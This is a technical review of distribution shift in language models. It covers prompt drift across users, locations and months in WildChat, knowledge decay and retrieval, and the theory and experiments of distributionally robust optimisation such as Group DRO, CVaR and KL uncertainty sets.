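Random pairs of samples from WildChat had an average MAUVE score of 0.96. The average was 0.61 between user groups, 0.54 over time and 0.05 between locations, so the shift in all three splits was far larger than chance would produce. The splits ranked in the same order on two other measures, one based on shared word sequences.

The order of the MAUVE scores is more meaningful than their exact values. *SOL* (2026) reports that MAUVE scores change with the number of samples and clusters, and were still changing at 5,000 samples. LENS used 1,000 samples, and its random pairs provide a fair baseline at that size, but its scores are not comparable with those of studies that used other sample sizes.

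The location score may also reflect a few people who wrote many prompts more than regional habits. Both of the Pennsylvania prompts that Seegmiller and Preum print are requests for a script about college sports, and both from Massachusetts are requests for a "vividly detailed" story. The example from Paris is in French, although the data was meant to be English only.

### What the loss rates mean

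The table gives averages over the three base models. The last column shows how often each model would lose if the two were equally good and split the decided comparisons evenly.

| Split | MAUVE | Lost (%) | Won (%) | Tied (%) | Lost if equal (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 0.54 | 44.4 | 37.1 | 15.9 | 40.7 |
| User group | 0.61 | 87.2 | 1.8 | 9.3 | 44.5 |
| Location | 0.05 | 88.2 | 1.0 | 8.8 | 44.6 |

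If the models were equally good, each would lose about 43% of comparisons over all 192 settings, so the headline 73% should be compared with that figure. Over time the difference is small, 44% against 41%. In a single setting, with 100 prompts, the gap between losses and wins has a standard error of about 9 points, so only the averages are informative.

Seegmiller and Preum find that shift and loss rate both rise as the gap between training and test months grows. This is weak evidence that one causes the other, because anything else that changed steadily during the year would produce the same pattern.

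MAUVE does not predict the loss rate across the three splits (time, user group and location). Prompts differ less between user groups than between months, yet models tested across user groups lose twice as often. For models trained on prompts from Tokyo and tested on California, the MAUVE score was 0.54, the same as the average over time, but the models lost 77% of comparisons. Part of the reason is that the oracles differ. For a test on month 7, only about an eighth of the oracle's data comes from month 7, and half comes from months 0–3, which the other model may also have trained on. For user groups and locations, all of the oracle's data comes from the target.

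Older studies also found that the distance between texts is an unreliable guide to performance. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of performance drop, one relative to the model's score on its own domain and one relative to the score of a model trained on the target domain. For fine-tuned sentiment classifiers, a symmetric variant of KL divergence had a correlation of 0.43 with the first drop and 0.73 with the second. For natural language inference, the correlations were 0.02 and 0.16. *Domain Divergences* (2020) reported more favourable results from comparing 12 measures over 130 adaptation scenarios. Measures based on contextual word vectors predicted drops best, and simpler word-frequency measures were still reliable.

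The proxy A-distance has a similar weakness. If a classifier could separate British from American prompts by spelling alone, the distance would be close to its maximum of 2, even if the language model handled both equally well.

The loss rate in LENS corresponds to the second kind of drop. It shows that data from the target setting would have produced a better model, but not that a model's answers got worse when the prompts changed. A model could lose to its oracle while answering new prompts as well as old ones.

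### Problems with the design

The oracle won about 98% of the decided comparisons across user groups and locations. This is suspicious, because both models had the same base and training procedure, and the user groups overlapped considerably. Better training answers in one group cannot explain it, because each pair of groups was compared in both directions, so the advantage would help the oracle in one direction and hurt it in the other. A judge bias towards whichever answer comes first is also an unlikely explanation, since the same judge gave nearly even results in the comparisons across time.

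Repeated templates may be part of the explanation. Seegmiller and Preum removed identical prompts, but one template for writing short chat replies still appeared several times in their manual sample of high-volume users. An oracle trained on a user's template has an advantage when the same template appears in the test. Comparing two models trained on separate random samples from the same group would be a simple control. LENS uses random pairs to measure shift but not to measure loss rates.

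The results over time may instead reflect a change in the mix of OpenAI models that wrote the answers LENS trains on. Zhao and colleagues report that they suspended the GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 for budget reasons, and that GPT-4 handled most conversations from January 2024. Oracles with later data therefore imitated more GPT-4 answers. If the judge prefers that style, these oracles would win more often even if users' prompts had stayed the same. The gap between losses and wins is only 7 points, so this could account for much of the effect.

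IP addresses also don't reliably identify individual people. Zhao and colleagues saw addresses change during conversations, and many people can share one network. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) analysed a larger release of WildChat and removed 3,099 addresses that probably belonged to shared networks. Those addresses accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. A "high-volume user" in LENS could be a school or a computer program rather than one person.

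Some of the change over time comes from passing fashions. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) found that 4,335 of about 27,000 sampled WildChat conversations were based on a viral recipe for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Seegmiller and Preum's main example of a later prompt is a Midjourney prompt of this type.

Prompts did change, though, in Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a mainstream product that Hicke and Tomlinson studied from April to September 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of conversations, while requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users barely changed their habits, and most of the shift came from new users who behaved differently. More data from existing users would therefore do little to prepare a model for this shift. WildChat's users are unusual. Creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations among its least active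 users, compared with 3.5% among Copilot's least active users.

LENS is most relevant to organisations that fine-tune a small model on prompts from their first users. They have good reason to test the model on new groups and collect examples from them, though how much this helps will remain uncertain until someone runs the missing control. The study provides much less evidence about frontier assistants, whose developers train them on far more varied data. OpenAI models answered the prompts from every group in WildChat, and LENS uses those answers as training targets without checking whether their quality differed between groups or months.

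### How models age

Experiments on language modelling isolate the effect of time better. Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, trained two models of 287 million parameters on equal amounts of text. One model's data ended in September 2017, while the other's included articles from 2018 and 2019. They tested both on held-out articles from those two years using *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word. On one news collection, the model with older data scored 22.45 and the other scored 21.11. On a larger collection, the scores were 21.33 and 18.38, a 16% difference. The disadvantage of older data grew as the test articles got later, and it grew just as fast for a model 60% larger.

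Nouns accounted for most of this, and performance worsened fastest on names and numbers. On words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", the older model's perplexity was about 110, five times its overall perplexity.

A later benchmark, Daily Oracle, tests what models know and can predict about the news. For *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) had language models write 31,510 questions from articles published between 2020 and 2024. Over that period, the average accuracy of eight models fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true/false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple choice. GPT-4's knowledge cut-off (the date of its latest training data) was April 2023. Its multiple-choice accuracy fell from 66.8% on questions about 2022 to 51.6% on questions about 2024.

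These declines combine several effects. Questions about events after the cut-off test forecasting, which is harder than the recall tested by earlier questions. Dai and colleagues also count refusals as errors, which pushed two models below 50% on true/false questions. All the models declined faster from about September 2021, even those with cut-offs in 2023 or 2024. Dai and colleagues suggest this is because training corpora contain more text from before that date, but the later questions may just be harder.

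Models' medical knowledge also declines before their official cut-off. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models on current clinical guidelines and found that accuracy fell roughly linearly as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the cut-off. A likely reason is that fewer documents discuss recent guidelines than older ones. GPT-5 knew more of the current guidelines than small models did, but it was also less accurate on newer ones. A published cut-off therefore overstates how recent a model's knowledge is, and *LLMLagBench* (2025) notes that the real cut-off is often hard to establish.

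### How much retrieval and updated context help

If a model's problem is outdated facts, putting current text in the prompt should solve it, and in the simplest case it does. Lazaridou and colleagues gave two models news articles from 2009 and questions about them. The model trained on text up to the end of 2008 scored 0.47 on a 0-to-1 scale, the same as the one trained on text up to the end of 2009. But this was a lenient test, because the gap was only one year and both models were weak.

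Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, found a large loss of accuracy when passages differed from the versions in a model's training data, even with the answer in the prompt. They took Wikipedia passages from six question-answering datasets, collected later versions by human editors, and measured how similar each version was to the one in the training data. On yes/no questions from BoolQ, OLMo-2-7B answered 71.1% correctly with the most similar passages and 12.5% with the least similar. People's accuracy showed no consistent decline.

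A score of 12.5% on yes/no questions is far worse than guessing, probably because Wu and colleagues excluded every question that a model could answer without the passage. This removed 49% of the BoolQ questions for OLMo-2-7B. Without the passage, a model gets most of the remaining questions wrong, so it would score close to zero if it ignored the passage. The result may mean that small models fall back on an earlier belief when a passage looks unfamiliar, which is a narrower failure than being unable to read revised text. All eight models had at most 13 billion parameters, and nobody can repeat the test on most frontier models without access to their training data.

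When Dai and colleagues gave models the article behind each Daily Oracle question, accuracy approached 90%, although most models still did somewhat worse on later articles. Searching for relevant articles published before the event helped less, and Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse with articles that predated its knowledge cut-off than with none.

Finding the right document is a large part of the difficulty. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested models on 512 medical questions and added the abstract of the top search result from PubMed, a database of medical papers. This raised scores by 3 to 16 points on a 100-point scale, but the best model still reached only 42. Current assistants can retrieve more than a single abstract, since they can run several searches and open full pages, but they can still go wrong after a successful search. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tests this in GPT-5.6 Luna and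 other models, using 225 facts that changed after February 2026. It gives every model the same ten search results, so that a failure to use evidence is not confused with a failure to find it.

Retrieval supplies facts, but it does not teach a model how a new group of users likes its answers. That may require further training. When Lazaridou and colleagues kept updating their older model on new articles as they arrived, its perplexity on newly common words fell from 110 to 66, but the updates also caused catastrophic forgetting of older text.

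## The mathematics of training for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which prepares a model before a shift occurs, comes from operations research. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how many newspapers a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. For a language model, the unknown is the distribution of text it will process in use.

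### The objective and its guarantee

Where ordinary training aims to minimise the expected loss R_p(θ), DRO takes the worst case over an uncertainty set Q:

minimise over θ the maximum over q in Q of R_q(θ)

In the inner maximization, the adversary finds the distribution in Q on which the current model does worst. The outer minimization then improves the model on that distribution. If Q contains only p, the result is ordinary training.

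The guarantee follows from the definition of a maximum. If the distribution in use, q_test, belongs to Q, then

R_q_test(θ) ≤ maximum over q in Q of R_q(θ)

A model with a worst-case loss of 0.5 over a set of distributions Q has an expected loss of at most 0.5 on every distribution in Q, but this does not bound its loss on distributions outside Q.

Even inside Q, the bound may be weak. Suppose the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label. When the model predicts the wrong label, it has given the right one a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. A worst-case loss of 0.5 therefore only guarantees an error rate below about 72%. The bound also applies to expected loss, but developers can only compute losses on a finite sample. A model that has memorised its training examples has a low loss under every reweighting of them, even if its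 loss on new text is high.

Michel gives two conditions for a useful Q. Q must contain the distributions that matter in practice, and some model must be able to do well on every distribution in Q at once. Enlarging Q makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder. Most of the disagreement about DRO concerns this trade-off.

A small case shows how the choice of Q changes training. Four training examples have equal probability and losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0. The table gives their worst-case weights under several uncertainty sets, each explained below.

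| Uncertainty set | Weights on the four examples (%) | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training distribution only | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.65 |
| Two groups (first and last, middle two) | 50, 0, 0, 50 | 1.05 |
| CVaR at one half | 0, 0, 50, 50 | 1.15 |
| KL at temperature 1 | 10, 11, 12, 67 | 1.40 |
| Chi-squared with radius 1 | 7, 11, 14, 68 | 1.43 |
| Any weights at all | 0, 0, 0, 100 | 2.00 |

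Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, first find the worst-case weights, then use a standard result, Danskin's theorem, to treat them as fixed while computing the gradient. The update is an ordinary gradient step on the weighted average of the losses. The losses change after each step, so the weights have to be found again.

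### A list of known groups

The simplest uncertainty set is a list of groups, Q = {p₁, …, p_K}. Computing the inner maximum only requires calculating each group's average loss and taking the largest. Adding every mixture of the groups to Q doesn't change this maximum, because the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses and cannot exceed the largest. A bound on the worst group's loss therefore holds under every subpopulation shift among the listed groups, however much their shares change.

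In the example, suppose the first and last texts are in one dialect and the middle two are in another. The dialects' average losses are 1.05 and 0.25, so the adversary puts all the weight on the first dialect. The easy first text gets as much weight as the hard last one, because the adversary can't weight members of a group differently.

With text, defining the groups is hard, although the computation is easy. Documents collected from separate websites come with a source label, but the writer's dialect or age is usually unknown. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that collecting demographic labels is expensive and ethically fraught. The guarantee also doesn't cover an unlisted group unless that group is a mixture of the listed ones.

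### Unknown groups above a minimum size

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance, removes the need for group labels. For a chosen fraction α, the uncertainty set contains every distribution q that satisfies

q(x, y) ≤ p(x, y) / α for every pair (x, y)

This condition means that q could be the distribution of some group that makes up at least α of the training data. The remainder, p − αq, is then never negative, so it can be the rest of the data. With α = 0.05, the set covers the Scottish English writers from the earlier example, who were 5% of the training data, without anyone identifying them. (Michel's thesis prints the bound as α × p, which must be a slip. With α at one half, the four weights could then be at most 0.125 each, and they would add up to no more than 0.5.)

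To find the worst case, sort the examples by loss and give each the maximum weight, starting from the top, until the weights add up to 1. In the example each weight can be at most 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so the worst two examples share everything:

0.5 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.15

In general, CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction α of the data. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also use an equivalent form without an inner maximum:

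CVaR = minimum over η of η + (1/α) × average of max(ℓ − η, 0)

Here η is a threshold below which losses don't count. At η = 0.3, the formula gives 0.3 + 2 × (1.7/4) = 1.15 again.

Sorting millions of losses at every step is impractical, so Levy and colleagues find the worst weights within each mini-batch, the small random sample used for one update. This underestimates the worst case. In batches of two drawn with replacement from the four examples, the higher loss averages only 1.01, and a batch of one gives ordinary training. Levy and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as batches grow, and in their experiments with linear image classifiers it was negligible at a batch size of ten. Small groups need larger batches, because only about 40% of random batches of ten contain any text from a group that makes up 5% of the data.

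### KL balls and exponential weights

A *KL ball* of radius κ around a distribution p contains every distribution q with KL(q‖p) ≤ κ. In the earlier example, 90% of the corpus's sentences were formal, compared with half of the users' sentences, and KL(use‖training) was 0.51. A ball around the corpus therefore includes the users' distribution if its radius is at least 0.51. If the corpus had no informal sentences, no radius would be large enough.

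It is easiest to find the worst case by replacing the fixed radius with a penalty. Let ℓ_i be the loss on example i, and let τ, the *temperature*, set the price of moving away from p. The adversary then maximises

(sum of q_i × ℓ_i) − τ × KL(q‖p)

Define a candidate solution, with Z chosen so that the weights add up to 1:

q*_i = p_i × exp(ℓ_i/τ) / Z, where Z = sum of p_i × exp(ℓ_i/τ)

Taking logarithms gives log(q*_i/p_i) = ℓ_i/τ − log Z. For any other distribution q, it follows that

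log(q_i/p_i) = log(q_i/q*_i) + ℓ_i/τ − log Z

Multiplying by q_i and summing over the examples turns the left side into KL(q‖p) and the first term on the right into KL(q‖q*). After rearranging,

(sum of q_i × ℓ_i) − τ × KL(q‖p) = τ log Z − τ × KL(q‖q*)

Only the last term depends on q. It is zero when q = q* and lowers the total otherwise, so q* is the unique maximizer. When the training examples have equal probability, their worst-case weights are proportional to exp(loss/temperature).

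At temperature 1, the four exponentials are 1.11, 1.22, 1.35 and 7.39. The last example gets 7.39/11.07, or 67%, of the weight, and the expected loss is 1.40. The KL divergence from the original equal weights is 0.39, so the new weights are also the worst-case weights in a KL ball of radius 0.39. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 puts 92% of the weight on the last example, and raising it to 5 puts 32% there. Hu and colleagues find the temperature for a given radius with a binary search.

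*Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* shows that the formula also reduces the min-max problem to a single convex minimisation. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so for them the problem is still a single minimisation but not a convex one. *An Online Method for a Class of Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives a method for the non-convex case that does not store a separate variable for every training example.

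When the model generates text, exponential weights can be too sensitive to small differences in loss. The loss on a sequence is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so long texts have high losses. If two 100-token answers have average losses of 2.00 and 2.02 per token, their totals differ by 2, and at temperature 1 the second answer gets 7.4 times the weight of the first. Averaging over tokens avoids this, but the weights are then nearly equal unless the temperature is much lower.

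### Chi-squared balls

The *chi-squared divergence* averages the squared relative change in each weight:

χ²(q, p) = sum of p_i × (q_i/p_i − 1)²

This is the definition in Kuhn and colleagues. Levy and colleagues and Michel multiply it by one half, so a radius of 1 here is 0.5 in their work. If the radius ρ is small enough that no weight would become negative, the worst-case weights are

q_i = p_i × [1 + √ρ × (ℓ_i − mean loss) / standard deviation of the losses]

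and the worst-case loss is the mean plus √ρ times the standard deviation. In the example the standard deviation is 0.78, so a radius of 1 gives 0.65 + 0.78 = 1.43. The formula holds up to a radius of about 2. Minimising this loss means minimising the average together with a penalty on how much the losses vary.

Weights now grow linearly with loss. But the choice between a fixed radius and a fixed temperature can matter more than the choice of divergence. If the last loss doubles to 4, the chi-squared ball still puts 68% of the weight on it, whereas KL weighting at temperature 1 raises its share from 67% to 94%. A KL ball of fixed radius would keep the share close to 67%, because its radius limits only the weights.

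### Wasserstein balls and the distance between sentences

CVaR, KL and chi-squared sets contain only reweightings of the distribution they are built around. If that distribution is a finite sample, nothing in the set gives any probability to a sentence that the sample lacks. Almost all test sentences are new, so the guarantee strictly applies only to a set around the full training distribution, which the sample approximates. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) criticises KL and chi-squared balls for leaving out too many relevant distributions.

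A *Wasserstein ball* allows probability to move to new points. Kuhn and colleagues compare two distributions to two piles of sand. The work of moving a grain is its weight times the distance it travels, and the 1-Wasserstein distance is the least total work needed to turn one pile into the other. The ball contains every distribution within distance r of p. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) notes that such a ball around a sample can serve as a confidence set for the true distribution.

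The inner maximum is harder to compute, because the adversary must search over new inputs as well as weights. There is a simple upper bound, however. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, the worst-case loss is at most

average training loss + r × L

With L = 2 and r = 0.1, the bound in the example is 0.65 + 0.2 = 0.85. Kuhn and colleagues report that the bound is exact for logistic regression and many other linear models. Deep networks can have a very large L, which makes the bound much less useful.

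Text poses a further difficulty because sentences have no natural distance between them. "The drug is now legal" and "The drug is not legal" differ by one letter but have opposite meanings, while two good paraphrases may have few words in common. An alternative is to measure distance between vectors that represent meaning, but a point close to a sentence's vector may not correspond to any actual sentence. Wasserstein sets therefore suit local shifts such as typing errors, where the number of altered letters is a sensible distance, but are less suited to a change of source, such as from news to Reddit.

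Moving probability to unseen outcomes is much easier when the outcomes form a short list. *An Axiomatic Analysis of Distributionally Robust Optimization with q-Norm Ambiguity Sets* (Izunaga, Kurihara and colleagues, 2025) applies DRO to an old problem in language modelling, where a word that never appears in a sample would get a probability of zero. Suppose there are three possible words, and two appear equally often in a sample while the third never appears. If the adversary may move 10% of the probability, the best worst-case estimate is 45%, 45% and 10%. If the adversary may move enough of the probability, the estimate becomes one third for each word, whatever the sample contains.

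### When the hardest example has the wrong label

Suppose now that the last example, with its loss of 2.0, is mislabelled. That loss means the model gave the recorded label a probability of 13.5%. If there are only two labels, the model gave the true one 86.5%, so its prediction was right and its loss on the true label was 0.15. DRO nevertheless treats this example as the model's worst failure.

The mislabelled example's effect on training is larger than its weight alone would imply. In a two-label classifier with this loss, each example pulls on the model's output in proportion to the probability the model gives to the label that was not recorded. The mislabelled example already accounts for 62% of the total pull in ordinary training, and KL weighting at temperature 1 raises this to 90%. This pushes the model towards the wrong answer, so it may also misclassify similar texts.

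The problem also gets worse as the model improves. At temperature 1, an example's weight is inversely proportional to the probability the model assigns to its recorded label. If the model becomes more confident in the true label and assigns the wrong recorded label a probability of only 1%, that example's weight rises from 67% to 96%, assuming the other losses stay the same.

*DORO* (2021) identifies sensitivity to outliers as a direct cause of DRO's instability and poor performance in practice. *Contextures* (2025) illustrates this sensitivity with COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants that is used to predict reoffending. The accuracy of two DRO methods fluctuated widely during training, while ordinary training remained stable. Removing suspected outliers changed the DRO results sharply.

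*DORO* drops the examples with the highest losses at each update and applies DRO to the rest. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) includes a similar filter in its method and calls it an "optimistic" layer. The term fits, since many estimators from robust statistics, the study of data with outliers, come from optimising for the best distribution in a set rather than the worst, as Kuhn and colleagues note.

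Filtering can discard valid data, because loss alone cannot distinguish a mislabelled example from a correctly labelled but rare one. If the last example were a correctly labelled sentence in a rare dialect, the filter would remove exactly the kind of text that DRO was meant to protect.

### The case that these sets are too pessimistic

The four-example case points to the general objection that a set large enough to include a realistic shift also includes many unrealistic ones. The table shows how large each set must be to cover a change in the share of Scottish texts from the original 5%.

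| New share of Scottish texts | KL radius | Chi-squared radius | Highest CVaR α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.83 | 4.26 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 19.00 | 0.05 |

None of these sets is defined by dialect. A KL ball of radius 3.00 contains the distribution made up only of the Scottish texts, but it also contains the distribution made up of any other 5% of the data. If 5% of the labels are wrong, one distribution in the ball consists entirely of mislabeled examples. A model can do well on that distribution only by learning the errors, so Michel's second condition fails.

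Correctly labeled text can also be inherently hard to predict. The next word after "her phone number is" has a high loss even under a perfect model, because the context does not determine it. An adversary that sets weights using only losses will keep increasing the weight of such text, although more training cannot help.

Hu and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that in classification the model with the lower average error also has the lower worst-case error. This holds when the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The adversary can then only move weight from correct answers to errors, and how much it can move depends only on the overall error rate. For example, if one model errs on 10% of the data and another on 20%, CVaR at one half gives them worst-case error rates of 20% and 40%. They prove the result for f-divergence balls, the family that includes KL and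 chi-squared, except where the worst-case error has already reached 100%.

Hu and colleagues prove a related result for the smoother loss used in training. With an unlimited choice of models and full knowledge of p, DRO predicts the same labels as the best classifier for the training distribution. Suppose 90% of identical inputs have label A and 10% have label B. The adversary increases the weight of B, so the best response is to be less confident in A, but A is still the more likely label. They also show that for real models with limited data, DRO with a scalar output behaves like ordinary training with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers.

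These theorems do not rule out benefits from DRO. They concern predicted labels, but a language model's probabilities also matter. They also do not rule out a gain in worst-group accuracy, which can differ between two models with the same average error. However, they do imply that a low worst-case loss in a KL ball is weak evidence that a classifier will predict better labels after a shift.

### Narrower uncertainty sets

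The usual solution is to restrict Q. Hu and colleagues let the adversary change the shares of groups but not the distribution within each group. The adversary can then give a mislabelled example more weight only by giving its whole group more weight. If the group has 1,000 examples, the mislabelled one can receive at most 0.1% of the total weight, even if the group receives all of it.

They tested this with linear classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into seven broad topics, treating the original newsgroups as groups. Unrestricted KL weighting raised the ordinary error rate from 19.0% to 20.6% and the error rate under the worst shift between groups from 35.6% to 37.8%. The group version lowered the worst-shift error rate to 31.1% but raised the ordinary error rate to 23.3%.

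A second restriction permits only covariate shift, so each weight may depend on the input x but not on the label y. In the example above, the adversary can then no longer give extra weight to only the 10% of identical inputs with label B. The restriction helps much less with real text, because almost every input is unique and an unrestricted function of x can still give a huge weight to a single mislabelled sentence.

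The restriction therefore works only if the weights must also follow some simple pattern. In 2021, Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig proposed training a language model as the adversary, which assigns probabilities to texts and labels. Q then contains only distributions that this model can represent. Their 2022 paper, *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, replaced the language model with a network that outputs the weight r(x, y) = q(x, y)/p(x, y) directly. These weights must average 1 over the training data, or the adversary could raise the loss simply by increasing all of them.

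An adversarial network of limited size can easily learn to give more weight to a dialect or a topic, because many examples share the same features. It should have more trouble picking out scattered label errors that have nothing in common, although a network large enough to memorise the training set could still do so. Systematic errors, however, follow a learnable pattern. If annotators regularly mark harmless remarks in one dialect as abusive, the adversary will give more weight to those mislabelled remarks, just as it would to a group on which the model really performs poorly.

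## Experiments on worst-case training when the groups are known

When every training example has a group label, the adversary only chooses how much weight each group gets. *Group DRO* trains a neural network against such an adversary. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced the algorithm usually used for this method and tested it on one language task and two image tasks.

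### Two rounds of Group DRO

The algorithm keeps one weight per group, and the weights start equal. Each round has three steps:

1. Compute the model's average loss on each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × its loss), where η is a step size, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the model with a gradient step on the weighted sum of the group losses.

The table follows three groups through two rounds with η = 0.5. All the losses are invented.

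| Group | Loss in round 1 | New weight (%) | Loss in round 2 | New weight (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.2 | 26.2 | 0.3 | 22.7 |
| B | 0.5 | 30.5 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
| C | 1.2 | 43.3 | 0.8 | 48.1 |

In the first round, C's weight grows by a factor of exp(0.6) = 1.82 before rescaling, and A's by only exp(0.1) = 1.11. The gradient step then lowers C's loss to 0.8, while A's loss rises a little because A now has less weight. C still has the highest loss, so its weight keeps growing, though more slowly. The ratio between two groups' weights stops changing only when their losses are equal.

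In practice, the losses come from small random batches, and a run takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which switched directly to the worst groups at every step, was unstable in some settings.

### Negation in natural language inference

The language task used MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for natural language inference that contains the misleading link between negation and contradiction described earlier. Sagawa and colleagues combined the three labels with the presence or absence of negation to make six groups. The smallest group had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples and consisted of pairs with negation where the second sentence follows from the first. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained model from 2018.

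| Training length | Method | Average test accuracy (%) | Worst-group training accuracy (%) | Worst-group test accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Until convergence | ERM | 82.5 | 99.9 | 65.7 |
| Until convergence | Group DRO | 82.0 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| Stopped early | ERM | 82.8 | 78.6 | 66.0 |
| Stopped early | Group DRO | 81.4 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

Group DRO gained almost nothing in the long runs. Both models got at least 99% of the training pairs right in every group, but they misclassified about a third of the test pairs in their worst group. Once every group's loss is close to zero, the group weights barely change and almost no gradient is left to reweight. The remaining errors are failures to generalise, which reweighting memorised examples cannot correct.

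Early stopping prevents the model from fitting every training example. With early stopping, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11.7 points over ERM and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points. Early stopping did not improve ERM, so the gain required both Group DRO and early stopping.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. A model that can't fit every example has to get some wrong, and ERM gives up accuracy on the rare groups. The image results fit this explanation. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, Sagawa and colleagues used a strong penalty on large parameters to prevent a perfect fit. ERM then classified only 40.4% of the worst group's training images correctly, compared with 93.4% for Group DRO. On MultiNLI, the difference in worst-group training accuracy was 4.7 points, much smaller than the difference on the test set, so the trade-off probably isn't the whole explanation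 there. The stronger penalty didn't help BERT either.

The results on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs placed on land or water backgrounds, are an exception to the main finding. Both methods fitted the training data perfectly, but Group DRO reached 76.9% accuracy in the worst group and ERM reached 60.0%. Worst-case and average training can therefore produce different models even when both reach zero training error.

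The overfitting problem arises mainly in fine-tuning, where a large model can easily memorise a small dataset. It should matter less in pretraining, where a model sees most of its text only a few times.

### Whether balancing the groups works as well

If models do badly on rare groups because those groups are rare, balancing the groups in training may be enough. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared the leading methods with two simple forms of balancing, which discard examples from larger groups or give smaller groups more weight. They report that balancing matched the best methods, trained faster and added no settings to tune. They also found that group labels matter more for choosing between trained models than for training them.

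Sagawa and colleagues had already compared Group DRO with a form of balancing that draws examples from every group equally often. They chose the stopping point for all three methods by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
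| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Balancing achieves most of the gain on the two image tasks but none of it on MultiNLI. Choosing the model by its accuracy on the worst group cannot explain the MultiNLI gain, since the ERM model was chosen the same way and stayed at 66.4%.

The size of the smallest group may explain why balancing fails there. If a sixth of all draws come from 1,521 pairs, each of those pairs appears about 23 times in a run of 206,175 draws, which makes memorisation more likely. Balancing the groups by discarding data would leave six groups of 1,521 pairs, or 4% of the training set. Group DRO sets its weights by loss rather than size, so a small group that the model already handles well gets no extra weight. The evidence comes from one dataset and one old model, and the method's own proponents ran the tests.

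Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses, some fixed set of weights always gives the same model as worst-case training. For non-convex losses, they construct an example with two data points where worst-case training reaches a worst loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting ends at 1.0. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) analyses a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible margin between two classes, and proves that discarding data to balance the groups lowers its worst-group error when the data has heavy tails. This classifier depends on the most extreme examples, and a larger group tends to have more of them.

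*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes keeping the trained network and refitting only its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a label. This takes less compute. If the title's claim is right, ordinary training already learns the features the rare groups need, and the last layer merely relies too much on the misleading ones. The convexity result partly supports the proposal. With the other layers frozen and the usual loss, fitting the last layer is a convex problem, so some fixed weighting can match Group DRO there. But equal weights may not be the right ones, and no weighting of the last layer can recover a feature the network never learned.

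### Topics as groups in language modelling

In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) used topics as the groups. They started with 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews, added news until reviews made up only 10% of the corpus, and tested on new reviews. An ordinary model had a perplexity of 32 when trained on the reviews alone and 43 when trained on the mixture, even though the mixture contained the same reviews.

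The method sorts sentences into ten topics with a standard algorithm for finding words that tend to occur together. The adversary then applies CVaR to whole topics instead of single sentences.

A second change keeps the adversary from concentrating on news just because news is less predictable than reviews. Oren and colleagues estimate each topic's inherent difficulty with a simple model that predicts each word from the one before, and subtract this estimate from the topic's loss. In an invented example, the loss is 4.2 on news and 3.6 on reviews, and the estimates are 4.0 and 3.0. The adversary now picks reviews, where the loss is 0.6 above the estimate, over news, where it is 0.2 above.

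This lowered perplexity on Yelp by 5.5 points, half of the increase caused by the added news, and by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. When Oren and colleagues let the adversary choose individual sentences, perplexity rose above 80, because the worst group could consist entirely of garbled text. This confirms in a language model the objection that broad uncertainty sets are too pessimistic.

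The improvement on Yelp was uneven. Typical remarks about food and service became more probable, but some sentences about accidents and addresses became less probable, perhaps because they resemble news. These models are too old and small to show how much adding news to the training data would hurt a current model's performance on reviews, since a current model has far more capacity to learn both.

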